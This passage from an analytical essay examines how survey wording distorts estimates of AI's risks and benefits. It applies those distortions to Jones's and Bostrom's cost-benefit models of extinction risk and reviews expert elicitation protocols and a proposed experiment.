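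Netting on one side only distorts the balance more. If people subtract benefits from risks but not risks from benefits, the balance is 80 − 36 = 44. If they subtract only risks from benefits, the balance is 62 − 60 = 2, and it turns negative once they subtract more than a third of the harm. The evidence for netting is indirect and doesn't show which side people net more, so an analyst can't correct the balance just by dividing it by 1.3.

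### Unequal inflation

Asking about benefit and harm separately might inflate both estimates. If the benefit is 80 and the harm is 60, raising both by 10% also raises the balance by 10%, from 20 to 22. The balance turns negative only if the harm's multiplier is more than 80/60, or about 1.33, times the benefit's. For example, multiplying the harm by 1.5 and the benefit by 1.1 gives a harm of 90 and a benefit of 88.

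This can happen even if people treat good and bad outcomes the same way. Suppose the harm of 60 is a 2% chance of losing 3,000, and the benefit of 80 is a 60% chance of gaining 133. If people give unnamed outcomes only 41% of their proper weight, as the Tel Aviv physicians seemed to, they will estimate the 2% chance at 4.7% and the 60% chance at 79% when asked about each alone. The expected harm becomes 142 and the expected benefit 105, so the net benefit falls from 20 to about −37. The harm grows by a larger factor because it is less likely.

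### Inverse correlation

An inverse correlation between people's judgments of benefit and harm doesn't change the average net benefit, but it makes people's estimates of net benefit vary more. If the two judgments each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at r, net benefit has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r), which is 1.41 when r is 0 and 1.73 when r is −0.5. If the average person sees a net benefit of 1 and estimates follow a bell curve, the share of people who see a net harm rises from 24% when r is 0 to 28% when r is −0.5.

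Some of this disagreement may be real, because people can have good reasons to expect both more benefit and less harm than others do. But if their feelings about one side have influenced their estimates of the other, the disagreement looks larger than it should. We might even expect a positive correlation, because people who think AI will become very powerful should expect larger benefits and larger harms than people who think it will not. At r = 0.5, the standard deviation of the balance would be only 1.

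An analyst who takes benefit and harm estimates from different groups doesn't know r. If r is negative, assuming it is zero understates how much individuals disagree about the balance of benefit and harm.

### A gamble on catastrophe

Suppose AI causes a catastrophe with probability p, at a loss of L, and otherwise brings a gain of G. On average the gamble is worth taking if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which means

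L/G < (1 − p)/p.

Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers supplies three possible values of p:

| Value of p | Source in the survey | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Median, from either question | 19 times the gain |
| 9% | Mean for "extremely bad", in the list of outcomes | 10.1 times the gain |
| 16.2% | Mean for extinction or disempowerment, asked about alone | 5.2 times the gain |

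If the loss is eight times the gain, the gamble gains 0.19G on average when p is 9% and loses 0.46G when p is 16.2%. For any loss between 5.2 and 10.1 times the gain, the choice of question decides the matter. (Other differences between the two questions may explain some of the gap between 9% and 16.2%.)

The choice between mean and median also affects the result. Because the expected loss is proportional to p, the mean is the natural choice for an analyst who gives every researcher's estimate equal weight. But the mean is more sensitive than the median to people who answer 50% because they have no idea.

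This formula counts everything except catastrophe as success. An analyst could instead assume that G comes only with an extremely good outcome, to which the researchers gave an average of 23%, and that the remaining outcomes bring neither gain nor loss. If both probabilities come from the list, the acceptable loss is 23/9, or 2.6, times the gain. If the analyst keeps the 23% but takes the probability of catastrophe from the single-outcome question, the acceptable loss falls to 23/16.2, or 1.4, times the gain.

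If asking about the good outcome alone multiplied its odds by the same factor as a rise from 9% to 16.2%, its probability would rise from 23% to about 37%, and the acceptable loss would be 2.3 times the gain. Inflating both probabilities would therefore distort the analysis less here than inflating only one.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones builds a similar gamble into a model of economic growth. In the simpler version of the model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption per person by a rate g each year but has a probability δ each year of ending humanity. The longer it runs, the richer people become if they survive. Society should keep going until

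v(c) = g/δ,

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000. As people get richer they have more to lose, so v rises until another year of growth is no longer worth the risk.

Jones sets g at 10%. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should start and continue until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, it takes 40 years, over which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. But if δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so society should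 never start. Jones describes both values of δ as "completely made up".

The switch from running the AI to ruling it out comes at a yearly risk of 10%/6, or 1.67%. If an analyst spreads each survey mean evenly over ten years, the 9% becomes 0.94% a year, which would justify running the AI for 46 years. The 16.2% becomes 1.77% a year, which would rule it out. The two means fall on opposite sides of the switch only if the period is between about 5.7 and 10.6 years.

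In the second version of the model, society either adopts the AI or doesn't, and the extinction risk comes all at once. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) ÷ U(with AI),

where U is the total well-being of everyone over time, with later years counting for less. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. Jones calculates the cutoff for two kinds of growth with AI (10% a year, or an immediate jump to infinite consumption) and with or without a halving of the death rate:

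| How fast extra consumption loses value (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little to the life of someone who is already fairly rich. This ceiling doesn't limit the benefit of living longer. A lower death rate also directly offsets the risk of extinction, because both affect the chance of dying. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoffs for γ = 2 and 3 therefore rise to between 26% and 31%.

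None of the twelve cutoffs lies between the survey means of 9% and 16.2%, so choosing one mean over the other would not change the decision in any of these cases. Choosing the median over the mean would change it at the 7.1% cutoff, which lies between the median of 5% and the mean of 9% from the same question. The choice of forecasters would also change some decisions. In Karger and colleagues' forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below all twelve cutoffs, but the AI experts' median of 3% is above two of them.

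No cutoff falls between 9% and 16.2%, partly because Jones considers only two possibilities for the death rate, no change and a halving. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be about 12% longer if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Putting the same increase into Jones's equation, with γ = 2 and 10% growth, gives a cutoff of about 10%. AI would then pass the cost-benefit test at a risk of 9% and fail at 16.2%. With 5% growth, which the same experts expected by 2050 if progress is rapid, the cutoff would be about 8.4% and AI would fail at both levels of risk.

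Giving the future more weight can move the cutoff in either direction. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect the death rate, because extinction destroys more of what people value. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all future generations benefit from longer lives.

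The model leaves out the option of making AI safer first. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. *The AI Dilemma* extends the model by adding the option of pausing. Its author later found a coding error that affected the results on pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal in some cases.

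A later paper by Jones, which Jones (2025) draws on in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, is about how much to spend on safety. An error in p affects this decision more gradually, because there is no single point at which the answer switches from yes to no. For example, suppose a safety measure removes a tenth of the extinction risk. At $10 million per life, the figure Jones cites for a 40-year-old American, the measure is worth $90,000 per person if the risk is 9% and $162,000 if it is 16.2%. An analyst who used the wrong risk would overspend or underspend.

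### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches much higher acceptable risks with a simpler calculation. In the first model of Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years, and an unsuccessful one kills everybody. Launching it increases life expectancy if

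(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97%. If AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff is 33%. Both are well above 16.2%, so the difference between the two survey means would matter only if the gain in life expectancy were roughly four to eight years.

Like the gamble above, though, this calculation has no middling outcome. Suppose success has a 23% probability, the figure the researchers gave for "extremely good", and that AI neither lengthens nor shortens lives in the remaining cases. The cutoff for a 20-year gain then falls from 33% to 11.5%, between the two survey means. In the 1,400-year version, a 23% chance of gaining 1,360 years still far outweighs even a 77% chance of losing 40.

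Most of the paper is about when to launch, not whether to. Waiting lets researchers make AI safer, but people continue to die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk if society launches today, and d the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Expected life is longest if society waits

t* = (1/d) × ln[p₀(m₀ + d) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

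years, or not at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. (ln is the natural logarithm, and d is about 0.16 if safety work removes 15% of the remaining risk each year.)

For safety progress between about 12% and 22% a year, the formula gives an immediate launch at 9% risk and some delay at 16.2%. At 15% a year, the delay at 16.2% risk is about 1.4 years. If progress is slower, waiting isn't worthwhile at either risk. If it is faster, waiting is worthwhile at both, but the higher estimate still leads to a longer delay. For example, if safety work halves the risk every year, the best wait is 1.4 years at 9% and 2.3 years at 16.2%.

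In this model, the average person loses relatively few expected years if society chooses the wrong one of these two delays. With 15% safety progress, if the true risk is 9% but society waits 1.4 years because it believes the risk is 16.2%, the average person loses about 17 of 1,274 expected years. If the true risk is instead 16.2% and society launches at once, the loss is about 6 of 1,179. The losses are small because the two options are nearly equal close to the point where the decision switches.

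Assumptions about values can matter more. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is about eight months if the initial risk is 20% and safety progress is 10% a year. Discounting the future by 3% a year raises it to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people also value each additional year of life somewhat less than the one before, the best delay is 1.1 years.

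Bostrom also models safety tests that reveal information about the risk, so that society launches earlier when the system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing. This makes the decision depend less on the initial estimate, but the model still needs one. Bostrom gives equal probability to seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. As with partition dependence, a different list would produce a different average. The 50% is therefore not evidence about AI, though using it isn't a mistake, because Bostrom presents the equal probabilities as a simple way to represent ignorance.

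All of these models count only people who are alive today. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that this view should not guide society's decisions. One reply was that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, because they care relatively little about people in other countries. Another was that the interests of existing people could be one part of a more plausible moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom considers the paper an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, although the practical approach it suggests is to move quickly towards highly capable AI and then be prepared to slow down before deploying it fully.

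Counting future generations makes L far larger. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the gamble is worth taking only when p is below about 0.1%. The estimates of 9% and 16.2% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are all above that threshold, so choosing among them doesn't change the conclusion. Switching from percentages to "1 in X" answers could still change it, because the public's estimates in those two formats were much further apart.

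### Does cost-benefit analysis correct the errors or inherit them?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people need cost-benefit analysis because their intuitions about risk are unreliable. His *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000) lists several problems that such analysis can counteract, including intense emotional reactions, looking at cases in isolation, and thinking about a policy's benefits without noticing its costs.

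Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, applies this to the inverse correlation between risk and benefit. Borrowing an idea from Howard Margolis, he suggests that ordinary people are often more frightened than experts because they see a technology's risks but not its benefits. When they see the benefits but not the risks, they are too relaxed. In one of his examples, parents demanded the removal of asbestos from New York schools, although experts thought the risk was small. The parents changed their minds when they learned that the work would close the schools for weeks. A cost-benefit analysis would have shown them the closures from the start.

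If Sunstein is right, asking people about both sides should make their judgments more accurate. Skagerlund and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against a simple version of this claim, because average ratings hardly differed between people who judged one side and people who judged both. But the parents learned about a specific cost they would have to bear, which is a much stronger reason to reconsider than merely rating the benefits of keeping the schools open.

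Listing both risks and benefits may keep people from forgetting one of them, but it doesn't correct the numbers on the list. Sunstein's advice to follow statistical evidence instead of public perceptions works well for risks like asbestos, where an analyst can use measurements of exposure and records of disease. No such records exist for AI-caused extinction, so the analyst has to rely on people's judgments. Expertise doesn't reliably protect those judgments from the effects of question format, as the earlier experiments with physicians and decision analysts showed. If a survey has inflated p, multiplying it by L won't correct the error but will make it look more precise.

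Sunstein himself notes that people will pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes of loss, although the second also covers terrorism. The AI researchers made a similar error when they gave a higher average probability to catastrophe through loss of control than to catastrophe from any cause. An analyst who used either figure in a cost-benefit analysis would carry the error into the result.

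Paul Slovic, whose work on the affect heuristic Sunstein was reviewing, trusts feelings more. *Rational Actors and Rational Fools* (Slovic, 2000) draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence, memory and logic were intact, but they could no longer connect feelings with the likely consequences of their actions, and they made decisions that were bad for them. Damasio concluded that the feelings people learn to attach to possible outcomes make their decisions faster and better. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) similarly distinguishes "risk as feelings" (a quick, intuitive reaction to danger) from "risk as analysis".

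Slovic accepts that feelings can be wrong, and argues that they mislead young smokers about the dangers of smoking. Many of these smokers expect to quit before smoking harms them, but in one study that Sunstein describes, fewer than half of those who expected to quit within five years did so.

Damasio's account suggests that feelings are most reliable where people have learned from experience, and nobody has experience of superintelligence. Feelings about AI are therefore a poor guide to p. They are more useful for judging L, because people's dread of an outcome is part of what makes it bad for them. Sunstein accepts that it is reasonable to give extra weight to risks that are hard to avoid or involve special suffering, but he doubts that ordinary people's fears mostly reflect such values rather than factual mistakes.

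An analyst who allows for dread should count it only once. Suppose dread justifies raising the loss from four times the gain to eight. With p at 9%, the gamble is still acceptable, because the loss can be up to 10.1 times the gain. But if dread has also pushed people's estimate of p up to 16.2%, that limit falls to 5.2 and the analyst will reject the gamble. Dread would then have been counted both in the value placed on the loss and in a mistaken estimate of its probability.

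Slovic also co-wrote a direct reply to Sunstein. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) argues that disputes about risk are partly disputes between cultural worldviews, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. It accepts that hiding this might protect the law from divisive politics, but prefers procedures that are rational and also respect people's different worldviews. Jones's and Bostrom's models of AI support part of this argument. The risks they find acceptable range from under 2% to over 97%, mainly because of assumptions about the value of wealth and longer lives, and about whose lives count. Better surveys of AI researchers would not settle these questions, because expertise in AI does not give someone authority on them.

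### Do the errors favor caution or speed?

A cost-benefit analysis will favor caution too much if it overestimates the probability of catastrophe, and speed too much if it overestimates the benefits. If asking about an outcome alone raises estimates of its probability, using the surveys of AI researchers would bias the analysis towards caution, because catastrophe is the only outcome the researchers were asked about on its own.

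The models, by contrast, tend toward optimism. Both Jones and Bostrom treat every future without extinction as a full success, so they give the good outcome a probability of 1 − p. With p at 9%, that probability is 91%, whereas researchers gave "extremely good" 23%. Some of the difference is legitimate, because large gains in income or health need not be as good as the survey's example of rapid growth in human flourishing. But in the 20-year version of Bostrom's model, allowing for middling outcomes cut the acceptable risk by a factor of about three. The two survey means differ by less than a factor of two, so the optimism in the model could outweigh the pessimism in the survey.

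The effect of netting depends on who is answering. If people subtract a fraction of the harms from their estimate of the benefits, and the same fraction of the benefits from their estimate of the harms, those who see a net benefit seem more in favor of AI than they are, and those who see a net harm seem more opposed. The average would favor caution or speed only if people netted one estimate more than the other, or if one group were larger or felt more strongly.

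Using an inflated p of 16.2% when the truth is 9% has the same effect on the simple gamble as multiplying the loss by 1.95. If an analyst wants to be cautious because extinction is irreversible, she can correct p, openly give the loss extra weight and explain why, and others can then argue about it. Nobody chose the extra weight that comes from the wording of a survey question, and it would change if the next survey used a different format.

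## How should AI's risks and benefits be elicited?

An analyst who has only a survey's published results can't undo the effects of its wording, but the people who write the survey can avoid some of these effects and measure others. Most of the steps require little effort or money, although few have been tested on questions about AI.

### Asking how large the harms and benefits are

The designer should start by naming an AI system, a period and the people affected. "AI" can mean anything from a chatbot to superintelligence, so two people may give different answers only because they picture different systems. The question also needs a comparison, such as the same world without the system. For cyberattacks, for example, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, specify the attacker, the target and the type of attack, and estimate a year's damage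 in dollars, first without AI and then with it.

The drawback is narrower coverage. The categories in that method allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack, so the researchers model only some of them and acknowledge that they can't estimate total risk. Similarly, a poll about a few named systems can't measure people's overall opinion of AI.

The survey should then ask for gross harm and gross benefit in the same unit, such as deaths or dollars, and tell people not to subtract one from the other. The analyst can subtract them later, which ratings don't allow. But any single unit leaves out things people care about, such as privacy, so those need their own questions. People may also ignore the instruction. To check, a designer can give it to only a random half of the sample. If that half reports larger harms, the other half was probably subtracting benefits from harms.

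Randomizing whether risks or benefits come first takes almost no effort in an online survey. It lets the analyst measure any order effect by comparing the two halves of the sample, though it doesn't remove the effect.

The question about the overall balance should come last, because people who have just said that AI does more harm than good may adjust their other answers to match. By the end of the survey, they have also thought about both sides, so their answer better reflects their considered opinion but is less likely to match what they would say unprompted. Moving the question also makes the results less comparable with older polls. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on AI attitudes, so it is worth asking a random part of the sample the old question in its old position, even if its wording is flawed.

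### A flawed question, rewritten

Verasight asked Americans whether they agreed that "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks." The statement doesn't specify a system, a period or whose benefits count, and asking people to agree with it favors AI. A better version would describe one use of AI:

*Suppose that throughout 2030 every US hospital uses an AI system that reads scans and recommends treatments, and a doctor approves each recommendation. Compare this with the same hospitals without the system.*

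1. *How many patients would die that year because of the system who would otherwise have lived? Do not subtract any lives it saves.*
2. *How many patients would live because of the system who would otherwise have died that year? Do not subtract any deaths it causes.*
3. *Taking everything into account, would the system do more good than harm, more harm than good, or about as much of each? You can also answer "not sure".*

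The first two questions would appear on separate screens in random order. Someone who answers that the system would cause 2,000 deaths and prevent 5,000 expects it to save 3,000 lives on balance. If she then says it would do more harm than good, she isn't necessarily inconsistent, because she may be worried about privacy or doctors losing their skills.

The new version has weaknesses too. It covers only one use of AI, and few people know how many patients die in hospitals, so many answers will be wild guesses. Telling respondents the current number of deaths would help, but it could also bias their answers towards that number. The designer could show the number to half of the sample and report how much this changes the estimates.

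### Asking for probabilities

No format for asking about probabilities is neutral, so a survey should use several and assign them at random. Some respondents would give a probability only for catastrophe. Others would give probabilities for the full range of outcomes, with some using a short list of outcomes and the rest a long one.

Using two lists also allows a rough estimate of partition dependence, the pull towards an equal share for each category. Suppose the average probability of catastrophe is 6.5% when it is one of five outcomes and 4% when it is one of ten. The equal shares are 20% and 10%. A 10-point difference in the equal share has therefore changed the answer by 2.5 points, which implies a pull of 0.25. Removing the pull from the first answer gives an underlying belief of

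(6.5% − 0.25 × 20%) ÷ 0.75 = 2%.

This correction is too sensitive to sampling error to publish as the main result. If sampling error reduced the gap between the lists from 2.5 points to 1.5, the calculation would give a belief of 4.1%. If it increased the gap to 3.5 points, the belief would be below zero.

It is safer to report the range of estimates across question formats. If the single-outcome question gives 14% and the two lists give 6.5% and 4%, the survey's estimate is 4% to 14%, plus sampling error, and analysts should run a cost-benefit analysis at both ends. Because one bad format could make this range misleadingly wide, researchers should decide which formats to include before they see the results.

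Consistency checks should come at the end, because people who have already given one probability may repeat it. Researchers could ask for the probability of catastrophe from any cause and of catastrophe through loss of control, point out when the second is higher, and let people revise their answers. They should keep both the original and revised answers. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe a visual check. They asked doctors for several probabilities about a diagnostic test, used the answers to draw a sample of 100 patients colored by test result, and let the doctors change any answer that made the picture look wrong.

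### What to publish

Pollsters should publish the full cross-tabulation of risk and benefit ratings as well as the two totals. With five-point scales and a "not sure" option, this table has 36 cells. Pew Research Center's sample of about 5,000 would average 140 people per cell, although some cells would be nearly empty.

If the table included answers to the balance question, it would show how many of the people who rate both risks and benefits as high think the benefits are worth the risks. Researchers should also break down the results by question order and format. Publishing anonymized individual answers would let others check anything these breakdowns leave out.

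### Do expert protocols improve accuracy?

When the answers are meant to inform a decision, researchers often get them from a small panel of experts through a fixed procedure called a structured elicitation protocol. SHELF and IDEA are two of the best known.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a package of documents, templates and software by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. Experts first make their own estimates, then discuss them with a facilitator and agree on one probability distribution for the group. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion.

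IDEA stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Experts privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. They see each other's anonymous answers, discuss them, and privately estimate again. The organizers then average the second estimates, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA on future events at the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of starfish on one reef. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and later checked 13 of the forecasts against what happened. In the second round, six of the eight group averages were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy.

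The evidence for discussion is weaker. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess after discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. But when a group's average changed, it typically improved only 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. There was no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the individual improvement may have come from thinking again.

Williams and colleagues used ten questions with known answers to compare SHELF with a plain average and with Cooke's method, a weighted average that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. SHELF scored best on two of three measures and Cooke's method on the third. However, there were only three experts, and they had answered the same questions alone before discussing them, so SHELF had the benefit of a second attempt.

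Their study also shows how much a question's units can matter. One expert's answers were far from the others' on the four questions that asked for a number per 100,000 people, but not on the six that asked for percentages. Cooke's method gave this expert no weight, but would have given them the largest weight of the three experts if those four questions had been left out.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, review the evidence for each step. They know of no large experiment that compares the protocols, and none designed solely to compare ways of asking for probabilities. They recommend always asking for bounds, because this should make people consider how they could be wrong, but say this has not been tested enough for one-off events. There is better evidence for weighting experts by their performance on test questions. In 63 studies with 322 experts,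 weighted averages were usually better calibrated and more informative than simple averages. However, it is hard to see which test questions would identify good judges of the risk of human extinction.

IDEA seems the better choice for advanced AI. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) warn in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that seeking consensus can make uncertainty look smaller than it is. In the forecasting tournament on existential risk, a single agreed distribution would have hidden the lasting disagreement between AI specialists and superforecasters. Both protocols suit questions about deaths or probabilities better than the question about the overall balance of risks and benefits, which depends on values as well as facts.

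### Protocols for AI risk

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, have adapted IDEA to AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which the researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had a language model that could solve a given hacking task but nothing harder. Their estimates averaged 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

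Seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. The researchers excluded two people's answers after learning that both people had misunderstood the question. An ordinary survey has no discussion to reveal such mistakes, so its designers should first interview a few people about what they think each question means.

The full method takes a lot of experts' time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies requires 50 estimates from each expert, all with bounds and reasons. Murray, Barrett and colleagues say that one model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so they also use language models as simulated experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) evaluates this approach more closely and cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with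 people's and had a positive bias. Simulated experts may save time, but they can't show how a question's wording affects people.

The SaferAI method estimates only harm. A matching estimate of benefit would follow the same steps for the attacks that AI helps defenders stop, over the same year and in the same dollars. To estimate the attackers' chances, experts would also need to know whether the defenders have AI. If some experts assume that they do, those experts' estimates of harm will already be lower by part of the benefit.

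### The missing experiment

None of these protocols tests whether people estimate AI's risks differently when nobody asks about its benefits. Skagerlund and colleagues' experiment did not include AI or probabilities. With about 190 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.29 standard deviations or more. A better experiment would use one AI system that could plausibly do both great harm and great good, such as one that designs new molecules and controls the laboratory robots that make them. The description should not mention medicines or weapons, because that would remind everyone of the benefits or risks.

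Half of the participants would rate the system's risks, its benefits or both from 1 to 7. The other half would give probabilities for two matching events: that the system causes at least 100,000 deaths worldwide in some year before 2040, and that it prevents at least 100,000 deaths in some year before 2040. Within each half, a computer would randomly assign people to five groups:

| Group | People needed to detect 0.2 standard deviations | People needed to detect 0.1 standard deviations |
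|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 392 | 1,568 |
| Benefit only | 392 | 1,568 |
| Both in blocks, risk first | 392 | 1,568 |
| Both in blocks, benefit first | 392 | 1,568 |
| Both side by side on one screen | 392 | 1,568 |
| **Total for ratings** | **1,960** | **7,840** |
| **Total for ratings and probabilities** | **3,920** | **15,680** |

The group sizes come from the standard formula for comparing two averages,

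n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the test will detect a true difference of size d four times in five. Halving d quadruples the sample. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 0.2 standard deviations is 0.3 points. If probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, it is 4 points.

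People in the block groups would not know that a second block was coming and could not go back to change their answers. Those who start with risk should therefore give the same average risk estimate as the risk-only group, and a clear difference would suggest a flaw in the experiment. The main comparison is between the risk-only group and people who judge the risk after or alongside the benefits.

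| Prediction | Risk judged alone, compared with risk judged after or beside benefits | Where the effect should appear |
|---|---|---|
| People forget the benefits | Higher | Ratings and probabilities |
| People subtract the benefits | Lower | Mainly ratings |
| One overall feeling drives both judgments (the affect heuristic) | The same | Ratings and probabilities |

The benefit-only group allows the same comparison for benefits.

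Supporting the affect heuristic would require an equivalence test. For 80% power, the test needs about 430 people per group with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,710 with a margin of 0.1. The margin should be based on how much people's answers differ from one another. The Swedish experiment based it on differences between activities instead.

Equal averages could still mean that forgetting and netting had cancelled each other out. Adding a second set of five groups, told not to subtract, would help rule this out but would double the sample. If the instruction works, it removes the netting, and any forgetting should then make risk estimates higher when people judge risk alone.

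Since the harm and the benefit in the probability questions could both happen, a study could ask one more group to divide 100% among four outcomes: only the harm, only the benefit, both, and neither. Two of the four include the harm, so people who split the 100% equally would give the harm 50%, as in a yes-or-no question. If this group still gave the harm a lower probability than the risk-only group did, partition dependence could not easily explain the difference, and discounted alternatives would be the more likely cause.

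A large online panel could supply this many participants from the general public. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had 2,778 participants, enough for the five groups of 392 if everyone gave the same kind of answer. Hanea and colleagues advise using four to ten experts in a structured panel, which is far too few to compare formats, so researchers need to test the wording in large surveys before an expert panel uses it.
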